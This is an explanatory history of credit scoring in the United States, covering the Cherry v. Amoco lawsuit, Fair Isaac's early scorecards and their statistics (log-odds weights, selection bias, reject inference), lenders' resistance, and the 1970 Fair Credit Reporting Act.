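# How credit scoring won acceptance, and what it shows about handing consequential decisions to algorithms

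## What a credit score is, and what it means for a society to accept one

A credit score is a number that ranks people by the estimated chance that they will repay a debt. The California company Fair Isaac installed the first commercial scoring systems in 1958, and by the 2000s American lenders ordinarily used a three-digit score to decide whom to lend to and on what terms. The sociologist Barbara Kiviat (2019), in *Credit Scoring in the United States*, calls the practice the paradigmatic example of algorithmic governance, meaning the use of data and formulas to sort people and decide what they get. Credit scoring drew hearings and lawsuits in the 1970s, but a generation later people were paying to take part in it.

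An Atlanta woman named Cherry sued the oil company Amoco after it refused her a gasoline credit card. Amoco's computer scored each application on 38 factors, including income, occupation and the company's past experience with customers in the applicant's postal code. The system automatically refused anyone whose total fell below the pass mark. Cherry, who was white, lived in a mostly non-white area that Amoco had given its worst rating, 1 on a scale from 1 to 5. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Georgia's *Cherry v. Amoco Oil Co* (1980), nobody at the trial disputed that she would have got the card with the same income and an address in an area rated 3 or better. Cherry testified that she felt humiliated, but she lost the case.

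On 26 January 2003, Fair Isaac ran an advertisement in the fourth quarter of the Super Bowl, which some 90 million people watch. Over pictures of families outside picket-fenced houses, a narrator told viewers that they would eventually have to think about "how lenders see you". The advertisement sent them to myFICO.com, where they could buy the score that lenders used. Fair Isaac had once fought to keep scores from the people they described. *What Lenders See* (Poon, 2012), a history of the company's scoring systems, identifies the advertisement as the first on national television to promote a credit score as something for the public to buy. A year later, *Web site sells direct access to credit scores* (Peterson, 2004) described a Californian who had checked her score every so often for 18 months as she prepared to buy a house.

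Public attitudes differed between the two episodes partly because the product had changed. Amoco used an application score, which a lender builds or orders for itself from what applicants write on its form, such as job, address and home ownership. The 2003 advertisement was for a bureau score, which uses only the repayment records held by a credit bureau, a company that collects records of people's debts and payments and sells them to lenders and others.

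### What a lender decides, and what the score adds

A lender hands over money now in return for a promise of repayment. It has to decide whether to lend, how much, and at what interest rate. If the borrower defaults, the lender loses the unpaid balance, but it also loses business when it turns away someone who would have repaid.

A credit score estimates the chance that a borrower will not repay. Poon (2007), in *Scorecards as Devices for Consumer Credit*, describes the early version as the odds that a person with a given combination of characteristics would default, based on how the lender's past customers with the same characteristics had repaid. The scorecard is a table that gives points for each answer or record, which add up to a single total. Modern scores use a stricter definition of failure. *Credit Scores* (2024), a study of how well a widely used score performs, says the conventional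 target is a payment 90 or more days late at some point in the next eight quarters.

Suppose that of 100 past customers with a certain total, 95 repaid and 5 did not. A new applicant with that total then has estimated odds of repaying of 19 to 1. The lender cannot tell from the score which applicants will default. If it sets its cut-off (the score below which it refuses applicants) just above that total, it turns away 19 people with that total who would have repaid for every one who would not. Setting the cut-off is therefore a business decision, and Poon records that management made it at Fair Isaac's clients. A lender with a working scorecard could lend to the same number of people with fewer defaults, or to more people with the same default rate.

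A score also doesn't show why people fail to pay. When the Federal Reserve (1976), the US central bank, proposed a legal definition of a scoring system, it referred to an applicant's "probable willingness and financial ability" to repay. But a record of a missed payment looks much the same whether the borrower lost a job or never meant to pay.

Lenders, Fair Isaac and the credit bureaus all make scores. Some retailers and finance companies devised their own points systems as early as the 1930s. Two operations researchers founded Fair Isaac in 1956. At first it built each scorecard to order from a single lender's files, and the scorecard was reliable only for that lender's customers. Its best-known product is now the FICO score, a bureau score that it designs. The three large American bureaus, Equifax, Experian and TransUnion, sell separate versions of it. In 2006 the bureaus set up a rival,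 VantageScore, according to Marketplace's *The history of credit score algorithms* (2022). Kiviat points out that a person can have dozens or even hundreds of scores, some of which estimate how profitable a customer will be. Someone who regularly pays late fees may do well on a profit score and badly on a repayment score.

A low score can mean a refusal. In a 2024 survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, lenders rejected about 21% of credit applications and were especially cautious with people who scored under 680, according to RetailWire's *Federal Reserve Survey Finds Many Americans Can't Get Credit* (2024). Perhaps more often, a low score means worse terms. The size of a loan and its interest rate depend mostly on the score, according to *Credit Scores*, even when a house or a car secures the debt. Outside lending, Kiviat describes car insurers that charge people with low scores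 more and landlords who ask them for a larger deposit or refuse to rent to them, so falling behind on one loan raises the cost of unrelated things. Having no score is a handicap too. In the research that Kiviat cites, about 26 million Americans had no file at the major bureaus, and another 19 million had files too thin or too old to score.

### How much of the decision passes to the score

Lenders that use credit scores may delegate more or less of the decision to them. A score may only advise a loan officer, who reads it alongside the rest of the file and then decides. Kiviat cites research at banks, credit unions and community lenders in which staff looked for the reasons behind a middling or low score, and gave credit to applicants who were polite and turned up on time.

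Under a stronger arrangement, the clerk follows the score cut-off unless a manager reverses the result. This formally keeps a human in charge, but it makes a difference to the applicant only if a manager reviews the case, and a written policy cannot show how often managers do.

Amoco's system and pre-screening both base decisions on a score alone. In pre-screening, a card company chooses a minimum bureau score and mails offers to people above it. Those below the minimum receive neither an offer nor a refusal, and they have no reason to suspect that anyone considered them.

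Even here, people still make much of the decision. They choose the factors and the cut-off, and they define a bad loan. Fair Isaac's analysts had to judge how long an account must run before they could classify it as definitely good. The lender hands over the judgment of each individual case. Cherry had nobody at Amoco to persuade that she personally would pay her bills, but she could still challenge the policy of rating postal codes, as she did in her lawsuit.

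### Approval, acquiescence and routine use

"Acceptance" of credit scoring can mean that people think it is right (approval), that they put up with it (acquiescence), or that institutions use it without having to defend it (routine use). Each needs its own evidence, and a society can easily have one without the others.

Approval is the hardest to show. The best evidence would be surveys that ask people who understand scoring whether it is fair, or choices by borrowers who had a real alternative. Familiarity with scores is not evidence of approval. In a survey by FICO, as Fair Isaac now calls itself, 59% of the general population rated themselves knowledgeable about credit scores, and a random group of consumers got 51% of the questions right in a related quiz. Similarly, the Californian home buyer's visits to the website show that the score mattered to her mortgage, but not whether she thought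 it should.

People who comply while disagreeing are acquiescing. Kiviat reports that individuals often believe they are more creditworthy than their score implies, and respond by working harder to raise it. They have few other options. The legal scholar Jonathan Weinberg writes, in the abstract reprinted in Public Citizen's *Weinberg article on the history of credit reports*, that the people in a credit bureau's files are not its customers and have no control over it, so their silence is weak evidence of consent.

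There is more evidence of routine use, both in the share of decisions that lenders score and in rules that presuppose a score. Bill Fair, Fair Isaac's president and co-founder, told Congress in 1979 that lenders scored 20 to 30% of all credit decisions. Scoring was already widely used, but it still had to be defended, as Fair was doing at that hearing. More recently, FICO has said that 90% of top US lenders use its score. A change in the complaints may be stronger evidence than either number. Kiviat finds that by the mid-2000s, legislators, regulators and scoring companies had come to treat it as an injustice that some Americans had no score.

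### Safeguards, interests and framings

The change has three possible explanations. The first is that legal safeguards answered the main objections. Laws gave people rights over their files, required lenders to give reasons for refusals, and banned the use of race, sex and certain other traits. The second is that scoring served the interests of lenders, vendors and officials, so it spread whether or not the public accepted it. It saved lenders time and money, gave vendors a product and offered officials a consistent way to judge loans. The third is the way supporters framed scoring, first as objective and later as a reflection of conduct that each person controls. Fair Isaac's booklet for borrowers, *Understanding Your Credit Score* (2002), for example, refers to "managing your credit health".

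Scholars emphasize different parts of this history. The law review article *Presumption of Creditworthiness* presents the scores of the 1970s as a remedy for biased human judgment. Weinberg (2024), in *Computers, Credit, and Human Dignity*, recalls that opponents at the time said the same systems were biased, relied on spurious correlations and offended human dignity. By the early 1990s lenders had stopped using a wide range of personal details and relied on repayment records alone. Weinberg argues that they did so for economic rather than public policy reasons. If so, critics had little to do with the change that did most to make scores defensible.

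The explanations also overlap. The *Equal Credit Opportunity Act Amendments of 1976* let lenders consider age if their scoring system was "demonstrably and statistically sound". The Federal Reserve's regulations then distinguished statistically sound methods from all others, and Kiviat argues that this pushed lenders towards scores to deflect accusations of discrimination. The safeguard had thus given lenders an interest in scoring, and had also given scoring some official respectability. Timing offers one way to separate the explanations. If safeguards mattered most, objections should have faded once the laws of the 1970s took effect. If interests mattered most, scoring should have spread when it became cheaper or more profitable, whatever people thought of it.

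### The main dates

The entries for 2000 to 2003 in *Credit score disclosure timeline, 1996-2005* rely on Greg Fisher, a campaigner who had pressed the three national credit bureaus in 1997 and 1998 to explain their scores.

| Year | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1941 | David Durand, a doctoral student, publishes a statistical study of which borrowers repay instalment loans | Kiviat |
| 1958 | Fair Isaac installs the first commercial scorecards, for a finance company based in St. Louis | Poon |
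| 1968 | A House subcommittee holds a hearing on credit bureaus and their computerised files | Kiviat |
| 1970 | Congress passes the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which regulates credit files | Marketplace |
| 1974 | The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans credit discrimination by sex and marital status | U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Georgia |
| 1976 | Congress extends the ban to race, religion, national origin and age | U.S. Congress |
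| 1980 | Cherry loses the case against Amoco | U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Georgia |
| 1989 | Fair Isaac releases a general-purpose score that any lender can buy | Marketplace |
| 1995 | Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored buyers of home loans, adopt the FICO score | Marketplace |
| 2000 | California passes a law requiring disclosure of scores to consumers | Fisher |
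| 2001 | Fair Isaac and Equifax begin selling people their own scores | Fisher |
| 2003 | Fair Isaac advertises at the Super Bowl; in December a federal law requires disclosure | Fisher |

### Who is missing from the record

The fullest record of how credit scoring won acceptance is American. Even *Risk, Data, Alignment* (2026), a study of credit scoring in Kenya, takes its account of the early disputes from Josh Lauer's history of the American case. The American record rests largely on congressional hearings, company papers and interviews, all of which favour people with a stake in the outcome or a place in an organisation. Poon's dissertation, the closest study of Fair Isaac, checks former employees' recollections against documents, but some of what they passed on is company lore. One example is the story that Fair Isaac wrote to fifty lenders and got one reply, which Poon calls "oft repeated"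 and later writers took from Poon.

Refused applicants appear in this record mainly if they complained. The Federal Reserve Board's *Annual Report to Congress on the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* (1979) says that the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, handled over 11,000 complaints and inquiries about the act in fiscal 1978, some 4,000 more than the year before. The credit union regulator received only 91 complaints of discrimination, yet its preliminary results showed that 63% of the credit unions it examined had broken the rules. Complaint counts are therefore a poor guide to how lenders behaved, although the gap does not measure hidden discrimination, because many of the breaches were faulty forms that few borrowers would notice.

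The regulator of national banks told the Board that it struggled to detect lenders who illegally discouraged people from applying, because its examiners worked from application files and people who never applied had none. The record of the Atlanta case is similarly incomplete. Close to 70% of the area's black residents lived in mostly non-white postal codes, all of which Amoco had rated low, but the court recorded only one applicant's reaction, Cherry's.

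## How lenders judged people before scoring, and how the first scorecards worked (1930s–1960s)

Before scoring, credit managers and loan officers at American lenders decided by experience and impression, a practice known as judgmental lending. Department stores set up credit offices in the early twentieth century, and their staff interviewed applicants in person. They noted whether someone looked "shifty", "evasive", "seedy" or "flashy" (Marron, 2007, *'Lending by numbers'*). They also inspected the applicant's neighbourhood and asked local shopkeepers for an opinion. Mail-order firms, which never met their customers, hired local attorneys and investigators to ask about them.

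Lenders who used these methods believed that repayment depended on character, and that an experienced person could recognise good character. National City Bank of New York, later Citibank, had the slogan "You can't lose money on an honest man with a job". Poon, who read the proceedings of mid-century trade conferences, finds that this belief also made lenders patient. They assumed that an honest borrower who fell behind had probably fallen ill or lost a job, so they renegotiated and kept in touch. The collections department therefore did much of the work of getting repaid, after the loan was made.

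Reported losses were low. National City Bank lost $9,321 on $26.2 million in 1934, during the Depression, and put its losses at the end of 1953 at 0.3% of average loan balances. These figures, which bankers reported to other bankers, exclude the wages of the staff who chased late payers. Even so, a manager with losses this low had no obvious reason to pay for a better way of choosing borrowers.

### Points by hand, and Durand's study

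In the 1920s and 1930s stores and mail-order firms began to replace interviews and local enquiries with standard questionnaires and coded customer files. Some then attached points to the answers. Kiviat (2019) names Spiegel, a Chicago mail-order company, as the most notable retailer to do so in the 1930s. These early systems gave points for factors including occupation, marital status, race, income and neighbourhood. Professionals got more points than labourers, and home owners more than renters. A points table made decisions more uniform, but it could also turn a manager's prejudices into a rule. Poon reports that by the 1950s Spiegel was using a system designed by Henry Wells, for which teams of women worked with punch cards and 42-pound calculating machines.

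The first known attempt to test lenders' beliefs statistically came from the National Bureau of Economic Research, a private research organisation. In *Risk Elements in Consumer Instalment Financing*, Durand (1941) first asked bankers and retail merchants which facts about a borrower mattered. He then gathered samples of loans that had turned out well or badly, with the details borrowers had given in their applications, and compared the two groups on each detail. If borrowers with good loans had typically held their jobs longer, he treated a long time in a job as a sign of a good risk. He could not get usable data on character or past payments.

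The lenders were right about steady employment but wrong on other points. The size of the down payment was the best predictor of how a loan for a car or other goods would turn out, although the dealers had called it secondary. Durand devised an index of how well each fact separated good loans from bad. For new cars, the down payment as a percentage of the price reached 46 on this index, while having a bank account and time in a job averaged somewhat over 20. Income was only weakly related to repayment on loans for goods, and not related to it in most of the samples of cash loans. Women were considerably better risks than men. This surprised several credit executives, who suspected that some other factor explained it.

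The findings on income and sex are hard to interpret because a lender had already approved every loan in the samples. Durand pointed out that his samples contained no paupers or unemployed people, so they could not show what happens when a borrower earns far too little. Lenders' selection may also explain the result for women. If managers accepted only women with unusually strong applications, those women would repay better than the men even if women in general did not.

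Durand also combined several facts about each borrower into rating formulae, which separated good loans from bad better than any single fact did. But he thought the formulae would interest students of statistics more than credit executives, because the formulae left out character and payment history and only trained mathematicians could follow them. He also doubted that lenders needed to be much choosier. They rejected few applicants and still made money, and they would have lost a large share of their customers if they had insisted on bank accounts, steady jobs and large down payments.

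Lenders showed very little interest. The sociologist Rona-Tas points out in *Credit assessment as formalized vaticination* that the calculations took a very long time before computers, and that most bankers found the mathematics hard to understand. Other academics built similar models from old loan files. Marron reports that they estimated their models would have prevented between 7% and 24% of the lenders' bad loans. But these estimates were made in hindsight, and Poon considers it unclear whether Durand's work influenced any system that lenders used.

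### Fair Isaac finds a customer

Bill Fair and Earl Isaac came from outside the credit business. They had worked at the Stanford Research Institute in operations research, a field that grew out of scientists' analysis of military operations during the Second World War. They started their company in 1956 with an estimated $2,400 and took on whatever problems clients would pay them to solve. One early job was a billing system for Carte Blanche, the Hilton hotels' new credit card. According to company lore, Isaac opened a closet there and found sacks of customers' payments that nobody knew how to process. The idea of scoring came from Earl Follett, their first scientific employee, who had already studied how statistics might help screen borrowers.

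The company sent fifty letters to lenders, explaining the idea and asking how it might work in practice. According to its staff, the only reply came from a Missouri subsidiary of the American Investment Company, the country's fourth-largest finance company. Finance companies made small cash loans to wage earners, and American Investment had more reason than National City Bank to worry about bad debts. In 1961 its president told the *New York Times* that the loans it had written off came to only slightly less than its net profit of $7.1 million. Poon gives its average loans outstanding in 1959 as $203 million, which suggests a loss rate around ten times the bank's.

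Fair Isaac had no product to show when its staff arrived in St. Louis. By 1958 they had built one scorecard for the St. Louis area and another for Louisiana, whose borrowers they treated as a separate population. By 1969 seven regional scorecards covered American Investment's 800 offices.

Fair Isaac built its scorecards from lenders' old paper records. An analyst, usually with a doctorate or close to one, chose a few branches that the lender's managers thought typical, went through their storage rooms and photographed the files of closed accounts. Each file had to show both what the borrower had said when applying and how the account had turned out. The work was dull and dirty, and some analysts brought their spouses, who helped without pay.

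The film went back to San Rafael, California, where office staff turned the handwriting into codes. They managed this until the late 1960s, when Fair Isaac signed a large contract with Montgomery Ward, the Chicago retailer that later defended scoring before Congress. The company then hired Carol Veris to organise the coding, and she advertised for local housewives who could do it at home. About 200 women were eventually on her list. They earned between 7 and 20 cents a file, or 70 cents to $2 an hour at the target speed of ten files an hour.

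Former coders told Poon that they could not simply copy what they saw. Every lender recorded late payments in its own way, and the coder had to work out what the marks meant. The formula that produced the scorecard's points therefore used data that already contained thousands of small human judgments. Other women checked the codes and punched them into cards, which could take weeks. Fair Isaac at first ran the calculations on other companies' computers, renting time during off-peak hours.

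### How a scorecard turns answers into odds

Suppose a lender's files contain 1,000 good accounts and 100 bad ones, so the odds of repayment are 10 to 1 before the lender knows anything about an applicant. Suppose also that home owners hold 90% of the good accounts and 20% of the bad ones. The weight of an answer is the natural logarithm (ln) of the share of good accounts with that answer divided by the share of bad accounts with it.

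| Answer | Good accounts | Bad accounts | Weight | Odds of repayment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owns a home | 900 | 20 | ln(0.9/0.2) = 1.50 | 45 to 1 |
| Does not own a home | 100 | 80 | ln(0.1/0.8) = −2.08 | 1.25 to 1 |

Using logarithms lets a clerk add instead of multiply. Without them, the clerk would have to multiply the starting odds of 10 by 4.5 for a home owner, then multiply again for every further answer. Fair Isaac found that clerks could add reliably at a shop counter but had trouble multiplying. With logarithms, the clerk starts with ln(10), which is 2.30, and adds 1.50 for a home owner to get 3.80, which is the logarithm of 45, apart from rounding. To remove the decimals, the analyst can multiply every weight by the same number. Multiplying by 20 gives a home owner 30 points and takes 42 from everyone else.

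An answer that is equally common among good and bad accounts adds nothing to the score. If 70% of good accounts and 70% of bad ones belong to people with a telephone, the weight for having a telephone is ln(1), or zero, even if the credit manager thinks it matters.

This method weights each trait separately, so it can give the wrong odds when traits overlap. Home owners, for instance, tend to stay at one address for a long time. In the extreme case, the home owners in the files would be exactly the same people as the long-term residents. Adding both weights would then raise the odds to 10 × 4.5 × 4.5, or about 200 to 1, although the actual odds in the files would still be 45 to 1.

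Real scorecards therefore weigh the traits jointly. Marron says Durand used discriminant analysis, which the statistician Ronald Fisher had published in 1936 and applied to telling varieties of iris apart by their measurements. The method sets all the weights together, so that the average totals of the good and bad accounts are as far apart as possible relative to the spread of totals within each group. The weights are proportional to S⁻¹(g − b), where g and b are the lists of average answers for good and bad accounts, and S records how the answers vary together within the groups. Traits that carry the same information end up sharing the points.

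A clerk saw only the result. Poon reproduces a sample scorecard that Fair Isaac printed in its customer newsletter in 1977. The table below shows how it scores an invented applicant on the six questions that could be answered from the application form.

| Question | Possible points | Applicant's answer | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years in job | 30 to 52 | Two | 30 |
| Finance company loans | 0 to 22 | None | 22 |
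| Department store accounts | 10 to 26 | One | 15 |
| Years at address | 30 to 42 | Eight | 42 |
| Bank account | 10 to 34 | Savings only | 20 |
| Total income | 30 to 59 | $800 | 47 |
| Subtotal | | | 176 |

Some of the points run against common sense. Someone with less than a year in a job would have earned 35 points for that, five more than this applicant got for two years. A credit manager who believed in steady employment might reasonably have asked why, but the card didn't include an explanation.

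Two more rows on the card used a credit bureau's report. They could add up to 26 points or subtract up to 50, so this applicant would finish between 126 and 202. If the lender's cut-off was 120, the clerk could accept the applicant without buying the report, and if it was 210, the clerk could refuse without it. The clerk needed the report only if the cut-off fell within the applicant's possible range, at 180 for example.

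### The applicants missing from the files

Every scorecard is subject to selection bias, because the files it is built from show repayment only for people who were given loans. For example, a manager who distrusts people without telephones might accept only 50 of 1,000 such applicants, all of whom he knows personally, and 48 of them might repay. The files would then show odds of 24 to 1 for people without telephones, well above the lender's average of 10 to 1, so the analyst's formula would award points for not having a telephone. If the lender trusted the card, it would start lending to the kind of people the manager had refused, without anyone knowing whether he had been right to refuse them.

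Durand warned in 1941 that because his samples came from loans that lenders had already screened, his formulae could only help to weed out more bad risks after the usual selection. Rona-Tas describes the problem as a confusion of two questions. A scorecard estimates how likely people who received loans are to repay, but a lender needs to know how likely applicants are to repay.

The industry's remedy is called reject inference. The analyst assigns the refused applicants an assumed outcome, adds them to the files and recalculates the weights. Analysts usually start from how accepted people with similar scores behaved, and often assume the refused applicants would have done worse, because the manager may have had good reasons for refusing them. In the telephone example, suppose the analyst assumes that 600 of the 950 refused applicants would have repaid. The odds for people without telephones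 then fall from 24 to 1 to less than 2 to 1, and lacking a telephone lowers an applicant's score instead of raising it. If the analyst assumes 800, the odds are between 5 and 6 to 1, and the lender cannot tell from its own files which number is right.

A lender could find out by lending to everyone for a while, or to a random sample of applicants. Rona-Tas objects that this is expensive, and that different people will apply once word gets around that the lender is not screening. The second objection is much weaker if the lender accepts a small random share of applicants without announcing it. The expense remains, though, and a business trying to avoid bad loans would understandably be reluctant to make some on purpose.

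### Why managers resisted, and what their employers wanted

Fair Isaac's veterans remember the 1960s and 1970s as their missionary years. Larry Rosenberger, who joined in 1974 and later ran the company, told Poon that lenders eventually accepted scoring "simply because it worked". But lenders could not know that until they had tried it, and for a long time most declined to. The company's explanation is that credit managers were stubborn, which may be one-sided because it comes from the firm whose method prevailed.

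Managers had serious objections to scorecards. As Rona-Tas summarises the case for human judgment, a person can judge an applicant as an individual, while a model can only score the category the applicant belongs to. A person can also respond to changing conditions and unusual cases, and can give a refused applicant a reason that makes sense. Managers also had a personal interest in objecting, since scorecards devalued what they had spent their careers learning. The historian Josh Lauer (2016), in *The End of Judgment*, describes them as resisting the "black boxing" of creditworthiness. A black box is a device that people use without seeing how it works. Credit managers could read every number on the card but could not check where the numbers came from.

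State laws also limited what finance companies could charge. The model law, drafted in 1916, allowed 3.5% a month on loans of under $300 and prohibited extra fees. Versions of it had been adopted by 34 states by 1941. Lenders could not raise their rates when wages and rents went up, so they tried to save on clerks, forms and storage. In 1955 a Cleveland banker told a trade conference that his bank had to earn about $5.50 on a loan, whatever its size, to break even.

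Fair Isaac was selling these lenders scorecards that reduced bad debts, which many of them regarded as a minor cost. The scorecards also required lenders to keep more records, when trade speakers had been telling them to keep fewer. One of the company's analysts said lenders weren't saving their files for "some bozo who wanted to build a scorecard".

In 1976 a scorecard cost about $32,000. Poon compares this with a small bank described in 1948, whose two employees made 776 loans a year for a net profit of $6,819. Prices more than doubled between those dates, but a scorecard would still have cost such a bank about two years' profit.

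Fair Isaac responded by putting the questions from the application form first on the scorecard, so that a clerk could add up a subtotal and often stop there without buying a credit report, as in the example above. Each report not bought saved about $1.25. Lenders could count this saving, whereas Fair Isaac had no figures on what fewer defaults would be worth to a particular firm. A lender had to skip 25,600 reports to pay for one scorecard, so the argument worked best on large lenders. This argument also annoyed the credit bureaus, whose cooperation Fair Isaac would need in the 1980s.

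Scorecards also appealed to large lenders because they gave executives more control over lending decisions. Executives set a credit policy, but hundreds of clerks and loan officers interpreted it, and head office saw only the totals. In 1957 a bank vice-president from Scranton, Pennsylvania, complained that when a loan officer died or fell ill, banks often discovered that all their credit information had been in his head. A scorecard put the policy into numbers. Two clerks in different towns would give the same applicant the same score, and an executive who wanted to lend more cautiously could raise the cut-off for every branch at once.

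Poon thinks this is what scoring was originally for. Data & Society, a research institute, calls scoring "a technology of process automation" in a summary of Poon's research, and distinguishes this from predicting how private individuals will behave. The distinction is useful because the early scorecards measured the lender as well as the borrower. Whether past customers had repaid depended partly on how hard that lender had chased them, which is one reason a scorecard did not transfer to other firms. But Fair Isaac's founders also set out to predict repayment, and they called their first product an "odds quoter".

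Early sales fit the interest in central control. According to Rona-Tas, large retail chains, including Montgomery Ward, Macy's and Bloomingdale's, took up scoring in the 1960s. They had already computerised their stock and billing and were looking for further uses for their central customer records. Banks were slower to adopt scoring. At firms that bought scorecards, executives gained control over decisions that credit managers had been making, so the support for scoring and much of the resistance came from within the lending business.

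Applicants had no part in this argument, and most would hardly have noticed the change. The *New York Times* reported in 1961 that American Investment's borrowers still answered the familiar questions about their age, marital status and job, and whether they had a telephone. Fair Isaac advised lenders not to reveal how many points each answer was worth, in case people changed their answers. Applicants who fell below the cut-off would have had little way of knowing that a clerk had scored them.

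## The alarm over computerised credit files (1966–1974)

Few borrowers in the 1960s knew that scorecards existed, and the first national argument about computers and credit was over credit files. It began with a government plan unrelated to lending. From 1962 a committee of economists under Richard Ruggles of Yale studied how researchers could make better use of federal statistics. Each agency kept its own data, often destroyed old records, and had little time for outside requests. This looked wasteful when a single magnetic tape could hold as much as 100,000 punch cards. In 1965 the committee proposed a National Data Center with authority to obtain machine-readable data from any federal agency that produced statistics.

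The planners of the national data center barely mentioned privacy in their reports. According to *A Study of the Movement for a National Statistical Data Center (1960-1967)* (Yorsz, 1976), they assumed that the confidentiality rules that worked at the Census Bureau would also work at the center. They never meant to include police or security files, but they failed to make this clear to Congress. Cornelius Gallagher, a New Jersey congressman whose subcommittee on invasion of privacy held hearings in July 1966, pictured all of a person's government records gathered in one place. He warned that "the computer neither forgives nor forgets", and newspapers saw the beginnings of a police state. By that autumn the plan was effectively dead.

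### From the federal plan to the private bureaus

The historian Lauer argues in *Database Panic* that the hearings led to a more startling discovery, that private credit bureaus already had much of the public under surveillance. *The narrative and the algorithm* (Lipartito, 2011) reports that thousands of local bureaus recorded marriages, divorces, deaths, bankruptcies, creditors' claims on people's property, and people who had left town without paying, as well as debts and payments. The industry's motto was "Your Credit Bureau Follows You like a Shadow". According to a Senate report, the bureaus had files on more than 110 million people and in 1967 issued over 97 million reports.

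Most of these files were on paper. Credit Data Corporation, a California company, opened the first computerised bureau in Los Angeles in 1965, and the other leading bureaus then raced to catch up. In March 1968 Credit Data's president, Harry Jordan, told Gallagher's subcommittee that the company could retrieve any of its computer records, which covered 20 million Americans, in two minutes. Kiviat reports that members of the subcommittee thought this was a joke.

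Jordan also told the subcommittee that Credit Data had no use for "qualitative opinion". This was shrewd, because the subcommittee was equally worried about gossip. In May the House Committee on Government Operations (1968) held a hearing on the Retail Credit Company of Georgia, which investigated people for employers, insurers and lenders. Jordan could present a computerised bureau as the respectable alternative to such investigations, and also had a commercial reason to do so, since standard codes were much easier to store on a computer than remarks about someone's character.

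Congress had stopped the economists' national data centre, but some members feared that one was growing up in private hands. *Agency Access to Credit Bureau Files* (Marotta, 1973) shows that federal agencies could already use the private files. The FBI was among the bureaus' largest customers. Credit Data's New York company resisted a summons from the Internal Revenue Service for its information on certain taxpayers, but lost on appeal in 1970. The court held that the government could demand relevant information wherever it was kept, provided it paid a reasonable share of the cost of retrieval, which in this case was 75 cents a report.

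### What people feared

The Senate banking committee listed seven complaints about the bureaus in its 1969 report. People might never learn that a bad credit report was harming them. If they did, they might be unable to see the file, and if they saw it, they could have trouble getting mistakes corrected. Bureaus did not keep files strictly confidential. They included subjective remarks about people's private lives that might have little to do with repayment, and they let public records go out of date, so a report could mention a lawsuit but not its dismissal. Finally, someone who had once paid badly might never escape the record, even after years of paying well.

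CBS News tested the bureaus' confidentiality in a programme broadcast on 17 March 1969. It invented a company with only headed paper and a rented mailbox, and wrote to 20 bureaus asking for reports on people whose names it had picked at random from telephone books. Ten sent the reports without further questions. The programme intercut this with an interview in which the director of the bureaus' trade association said that only legitimate lenders could get reports and that bureaus checked any lender they didn't know. The test proved him wrong, though 20 bureaus are too few to show how often such leaks happened across the country.

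None of the seven complaints was about predicting behaviour from statistics. The Senate Committee on Banking and Currency's *Fair credit reporting* (1969) examined a bill meant to protect people against "arbitrary, erroneous, and malicious credit information". The Federal Reserve (1970) similarly described the House version as a measure against inaccurate or misleading information. But a lender using a scorecard can turn down a reliable borrower even if every fact about that person is correct. The complaint about irrelevant personal remarks came closest to the later case against scoring, because it was about what a lender could legitimately consider.

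It is unclear how many ordinary people shared the alarm. Lauer, writing in Financial History (2017), argues that Americans had always known that lenders looked into their lives but did not care until the late 1960s. Consumer groups campaigned for safer products and honest advertising but made no demands about privacy. Lauer's admittedly speculative explanation is that people wanted the goods or the money more than they wanted privacy, which would mean that they tolerated the scrutiny rather than approved of it. Besides, even among people who knew that a bureau had a file on them, few could have known what was in it before Congress began to ask.

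### What the Fair Credit Reporting Act required

Senator William Proxmire of Wisconsin got the bill passed by attaching it to unrelated banking legislation shortly before Congress adjourned in 1970, which annoyed some House members. It became law on 26 October and took effect the following April. A 1971 note in the Duke Law Journal, *The Fair Credit Reporting Act*, explains its main provisions.

The Act limited who could get a report. A bureau could supply one to somebody who needed it for a decision about credit, insurance, a job or certain government licences, or who had another legitimate business need for it in a transaction with the person it described. It could also supply one under a court order or on that person's written instructions. Proxmire told the Senate that the Act would keep personal information from government agencies unless a court ordered its release.

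Suppose a store refused a man credit because a bureau had reported an unpaid bill for furniture he had never bought. The store had to tell him that a credit report had contributed to the refusal and give him the bureau's name and address, but it did not have to say that the furniture bill was the reason. The same rules applied if the store charged him more for credit because of the report.

The man could then go to the bureau, which had to tell him the "nature and substance" of everything it held on him except medical information. It also had to name its sources and anyone who had received a report on him in the past six months, or in the past two years if the report was for a job. Trained staff had to explain the file to him, and he could bring someone along, but he had no right to handle the file himself. The bureau could not charge him if he asked within 30 days of hearing about the refusal.

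If he disputed the furniture bill, the bureau had to look into it again, unless it had good reason to think the complaint frivolous. It had to delete the bill if it found a mistake or could not verify the debt, and tell any recent recipients he named. If the bureau kept the item, he could add a short statement of his side to future reports. Some critics doubted that lenders would take much notice of these statements. The Duke note found that persuasive, but pointed out that lenders make money by lending and so have a reason to consider them. It also suggested that bureaus might delete a disputed item to avoid carrying the statement.

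Bureaus had to drop most adverse information after seven years, and bankruptcies after 14. This dealt with the complaint that records were permanent, though one bad debt could still count against a person for seven years.

The Act had extra rules for "investigative" reports, which drew on interviews with neighbours, friends or associates about someone's character, reputation or way of life. Whoever ordered such a report had to warn the person that an investigation might take place and, if asked, describe its nature and scope. The bureau had to check damaging interview material again before reusing it, but could keep its interviewees' names secret unless the matter came to court. The staff of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforced the Act, decided that interviews with a person's immediate family did not count as investigative.

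Scoring exposed a gap in the 1970 Act's requirement to notify people of a refusal. A clerk with a Fair Isaac scorecard could often refuse an applicant without buying a credit report. Someone refused this way, for example because they lost too many points for a short time at one address, had no right to notice under the Act because no bureau had supplied information. Lenders that used scorecards to avoid buying reports therefore had fewer refusals to explain.

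### What the bureaus gained, and what critics missed

In return for opening their files, the bureaus got protection from lawsuits. Section 610(e) of the Act barred people from suing for defamation, invasion of privacy or negligence over information they had learned through the Act's disclosure rules, unless the information was false and had been supplied with malice or wilful intent to injure them. The man with the furniture bill could therefore find out about the error, but he could not sue for defamation without showing such malice or intent. If the bureau had negligently broken the Act's rules, he could sue under the Act itself and recover his actual losses and his lawyer's fees.

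This was valuable to an industry whose business was passing on damaging statements about people. According to Lipartito, the agencies that reported on nineteenth-century merchants faced a constant threat of libel suits, and partly for that reason they read their reports aloud to individual subscribers.

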